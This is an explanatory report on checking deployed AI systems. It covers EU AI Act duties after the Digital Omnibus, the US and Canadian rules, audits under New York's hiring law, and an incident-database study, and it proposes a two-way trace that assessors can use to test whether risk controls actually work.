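| Monitoring | Deployers follow the provider's instructions (Article 26), and providers collect performance data (Article 72) | Agencies watch performance and harmful effects | Departments check outcomes on a schedule |
| Action | Deployers suspend a system that presents a risk, and providers report serious incidents | Agencies stop using AI that misses the minimum practices, unless they get a waiver | Departments offer people a way to challenge decisions |
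| Number that forces action in use | None | None | None |

### European law after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's "high-risk" systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for these systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

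The Act also exempts high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 from its duties until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling unchanged copies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer, however, could use an old CV-screening tool indefinitely without these duties applying. The supplier also has a reason not to redesign the tool, even if a new design would be fairer.

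Article 27, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which people it is likely to affect
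- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

These items cover much of the chatbot company's register entry, but they leave out the metric, baseline and threshold. A deployer has to plan its response to a harm but doesn't have to say how it would notice one.

The Omnibus kept the six items but changed how deployers can document them. Where a data protection impact assessment already covers an item, deployers can now refer to it or copy parts of it. This avoids duplicate work, but staff who mainly copy from a document about personal data may miss other kinds of harm, such as a phone bot hanging up on callers with speech impairments.

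The official template is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and send it to the supervisory authority. The draft follows the six items in Article 27, so the final version is unlikely to require a threshold. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticised the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), and the Omnibus changed neither.

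More detailed methods exist. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers, though this is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. This avoids multiplying ordinal scores, and a good result on privacy can't cancel out a bad one on discrimination. However, staff still can't tell from a "high" rating when to switch the system off.

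Article 26 covers everyone who uses a high-risk system at work, and it comes closest to requiring an owner. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. They must also monitor the system based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions contain no useful metric, a deployer can follow them and still miss the harm. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The Omnibus did not amend this article but requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying it.

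Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, following a written plan. The Commission was due to set a binding template for the plan. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, replaces it with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The template will be voluntary so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but outsiders may then find the plans hard to compare, as they have with the risk reports under the Digital Services Act.

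Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose themselves beforehand. These tests don't show what happens to people once a deployer is using the system, and deployers have no equivalent duty.

The Omnibus did remove one obstacle to measurement. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias, subject to safeguards. An employer could use such data to check its CV-screening tool, though the provision itself creates no obligation to look for bias.

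Of the three hypothetical systems, only the CV-screening tool clearly counts as high-risk. A private employer using the tool would have to oversee and monitor it, but would need an Article 27 assessment only if the employer provided a public service. The water company's phone bot and the advice chatbot probably fall outside all three articles, although the chatbot's advice could lead to deaths.

### The US memorandum and Canada's questionnaire

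The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing one from the previous administration. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

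The power to stop a system is stronger than anything in Article 27, but it applies when a required practice is missing, not when the results are bad. An agency that monitors its error rate has met the monitoring requirement whether the rate is 2 per cent or 20. The memorandum allows agencies to use metrics in the impact assessment to support the expected benefit, but they may use qualitative analysis instead.

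Outsiders can follow some of this through the lists of AI uses that agencies publish each year. But in December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 of the 20 agencies that had them. That was before M-25-21, so it doesn't show how well agencies follow the new rules, but it is a reason to check the entries against the systems themselves.

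Canada's directive applies the scored questionnaire to systems that make or support decisions about people. The score places each system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision.

A department can lower its system's impact score by reporting safeguards. If its answers about them earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the impact score. A system with a score of 55 per cent, which is level three, would drop to 46.75 per cent, which is level two. The department earns points by saying that it has, for example, a process for testing its data for bias. It doesn't have to show that the process found anything or led to a correction.

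Departments must publish the completed questionnaires. By late 2025 the government's open data portal held a few dozen, while a new public register listed more than 400 federal AI systems. An assessor can use the register as a list of systems to ask about, but can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because many of the registered systems don't make or support decisions about people.

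### Tracing concerns in both directions

An organisation could complete every assessment on time and still have a control that stopped running in March. To find that out, an assessor has to follow individual cases through the organisation. The assessor can come from inside or outside the company but shouldn't report to the people who own the controls. The work has five steps:

1. Collect a year's concerns from meeting minutes, complaints, workshop notes and staff messages. The register is a poor starting point because it leaves out the concerns that people dropped.
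2. Draw 20 at random, and add every concern about death or permanent harm.
3. Follow each one forward. Find the impact statement or the written reason for doing nothing, then the owner, the control, its latest results and any decision that followed.
4. Draw ten controls that staff say are running, and follow each one back to the concern it addresses.
5. Ask each owner when a metric last crossed its threshold and what happened next.

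The assessor needs to see evidence of the work itself. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends looking for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened. It also notes that many companies have a log-retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system. An assessor can test this quickly by asking for the system's log from a date they choose.

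If a control is a test, the assessor can repeat part of it. At the chatbot company, the assessor can rerun 20 of the 300 conversations about dependence and compare the new grades with those on file. If the chatbot suggests talking to another person in only 11 of the 20, but the file shows that it did so in all of them, either the chatbot has changed or the original grader was too lenient.

The question about the last crossing is hard to answer with a policy document. The chatbot company would describe its June alarm and rollback, and the assessor can check the times against the server records. The company promised afterwards to treat any edit to the chatbot's instructions as a new version, so the assessor picks three edits made since June and asks for their release tests. The acceptance of the dependence risk expired on 31 August, so there should be either a new signature or a daily time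 limit.

If an owner reports that no metric has ever crossed its threshold, the system may be safe, the threshold may be too lenient, or nobody may be looking at the figures. The assessor can investigate by planting a failure. This means replacing 100 randomly chosen conversations in a copy of the 2,000-conversation weekly sample with 100 that graders have already judged sycophantic. The classifier should then flag about 303 conversations instead of the usual 235, which is over the stop level of 279. If no alarm reaches the owner, the monitoring is broken. The chief executive should know about the exercise beforehand, so that nobody withdraws a working version because of the test.

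### Counting 20 concerns

Suppose an assessor visits the chatbot company a year after release and draws 20 of the 150 concerns that people raised.

| What the assessor finds | Concerns |
|---|---|
| A written decision not to act, with a reason | 3 |
| No owner and no decision | 4 |
| An owner but no working control | 5 |
| A working control but no current data | 2 |
| Data over the threshold and no recorded action | 1 |
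| Data over the threshold and a recorded action | 3 |
| Data within the threshold, so no action was due | 2 |

Of the 20 concerns, 13 have an owner, 8 have a working control, 6 have a metric with current data, and 3 have a recorded action. If the company reported only the share with an owner, 65 per cent, it would look fairly well run. The share with an action, 15 per cent, would understate its performance, because three concerns needed no control and two never reached their thresholds. The company handled 8 of the 20 concerns (40 per cent) properly.

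With such a small sample, the share for all 150 concerns could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. If next year's sample gives 50 per cent, the company can't claim to have improved. The sample is better at showing where concerns get stuck. Nine of the twelve failures happened before there was a working control, so the company needs to assign owners and give them time to build controls; a new dashboard would do little good.

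The failures also differ in importance. The single case where the data crossed the threshold and nobody acted may be the most worrying, because the company knew about the problem. If that case concerned medication, it would outweigh all the others.

The backward trace is for finding unnecessary controls. Suppose seven of the ten controls lead back to an impact statement, one protects users of a feature the company has removed, and nobody can explain the other two. The company can probably drop the control for the old feature now. It should ask around before dropping the other two, because someone may have set them up after an incident that nobody recorded in the register.

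Neither trace reveals concerns that nobody wrote down. Interviewing a few junior staff and complaint handlers helps a little, especially if the assessor asks what they no longer bother to report.

### What checks of New York's hiring law found

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

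This law prescribes the metric and its formula, but it sets no threshold and requires no action in response to the result. An employer whose tool selects one group at 40 per cent of another group's rate has complied once it publishes the figure and notifies candidates, though it might still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required information from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

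The study can't show how many of the other employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool does. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may believe its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Galdón-Clavell gives the result as 5 per cent of "covered employers", but nobody outside the companies knows which ones the law covers.

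Galdón-Clavell also reports that 96 per cent of published audits had passing ratios. No whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 96 per cent, so the figure probably counts something else, such as individual ratios. Either way, it is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with bad results has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the calls didn't reach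 the right place.

The 17 instances are only possible breaches, and 32 companies are too few to give a rate for the city. But both reviews covered the same companies, so the difference must come largely from how the reviewers checked. The two complaints in two years were also weak evidence that employers were complying, since applicants often don't know that a tool rejected them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through.

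An audit under this law covers only the tool, however well it is done. At Barcelona's employment agency, Galdón-Clavell examined the whole process from vacancy to shortlist and found nobody aged 55 or over among the candidates, although that group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Checking how the software ranked candidates could not have uncovered this, because there were no older candidates to rank.

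A concern about age would also have been very hard to trace forward through the agency's process, because information was missing at several points. The agency's analysts kept no record of the keywords they used to search for candidates or of why they rejected people. The supplier didn't disclose how its software matched people to jobs, and the agency didn't systematically collect data on what happened after it sent an employer a shortlist.

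### AI incidents and legal duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in publicly known AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then analysed each record automatically, mostly with keyword searches, for evidence that the organisation had done what the AI Act, the NIST framework or the EU's data protection law describes.

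| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes | 77.1 per cent of incidents |
| No evidence of a serious incident report | 82.9 per cent of incidents where the duty would be relevant |
| Evidence of continuous monitoring | 9.4 per cent of incidents |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5 per cent of incidents |
| The organisation's own monitoring found the problem | 5 per cent of incidents (24 of 480) |

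None of this shows that organisations broke the AI Act, because Article 72 did not yet apply to any of these systems. The NIST framework is voluntary. A missing keyword is also weak evidence that a supplier had no monitoring plan, because a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe one. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future research to compare their automated coding with experts' judgements.

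In their most striking comparison, they rated 87.5 per cent of the incidents that organisations found themselves as at least partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders found. They acknowledge that the first group is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that how an incident came to light was part of the evidence for rating compliance, so finding a problem internally improved an organisation's rating and the method itself produced part of the gap.

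Another headline figure is that 99.6 per cent of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment. This matches 478 of the 480 incidents, but the researchers considered data protection law applicable to only 219. The nine provisions listed in their method don't include the one on impact assessments, so readers can't see how they coded it.

The figure for recalls and suspensions is more reliable, because journalists tend to report when a company withdraws a product. It suggests that organisations often act once a failure is public. The database can't show how often they catch problems earlier, since faults that staff fix quietly rarely get into it. An assessor inside a company can see both public failures and problems fixed quietly, and could ask how staff learned about their last ten problems and how long each had been going on. That would give a fairer answer than the public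 record.

### The risk of breeding paperwork

Many managers will expect such checks to produce more documents without making products safer, and some evidence supports them. Canada's questionnaire gives points for having documented processes, and an employer in New York can satisfy the law even if the ratio it publishes is bad. EU lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected.

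Checks can also make people more guarded. If an assessor may later sample any remark from a meeting, a reviewer may not mention a tentative worry, and a manager may prefer minutes that record very little. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off might have said nothing if they had expected to justify the feeling to an auditor a year later.

Without a check, people tend to believe their own reports. The city department thought 31 of 32 companies were complying until someone else checked. Amsterdam's outdated register entry for Smart Check is a similar case.

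The amount of paperwork a check creates depends largely on what the assessor accepts as evidence. Staff will produce policies if the assessor asks for them. The two-way trace relies on records that staff produce anyway, such as test logs, release decisions and the message ordering a rollback. The assessor shouldn't count anything staff have to write specially for the visit. Removing names from the sampled concerns would protect the people who raised them.

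The assessor needs an hour and a half for each of the 20 concerns and an hour for each of the ten controls, which adds up to only 40 hours, or one working week, a year. The company may recover some of that time by dropping controls that no longer serve a purpose.

None of these studies compares the harm done by organisations that face such checks with the harm done by those that don't. The checks do find broken controls and missing reports, but it is still an assumption that people are better off as a result. A company with several AI products could start to test this by tracing a random half in the first year and the rest in the second. If staff repaired faults no faster in the products traced first, the company would have good reason to spend that week on something else.
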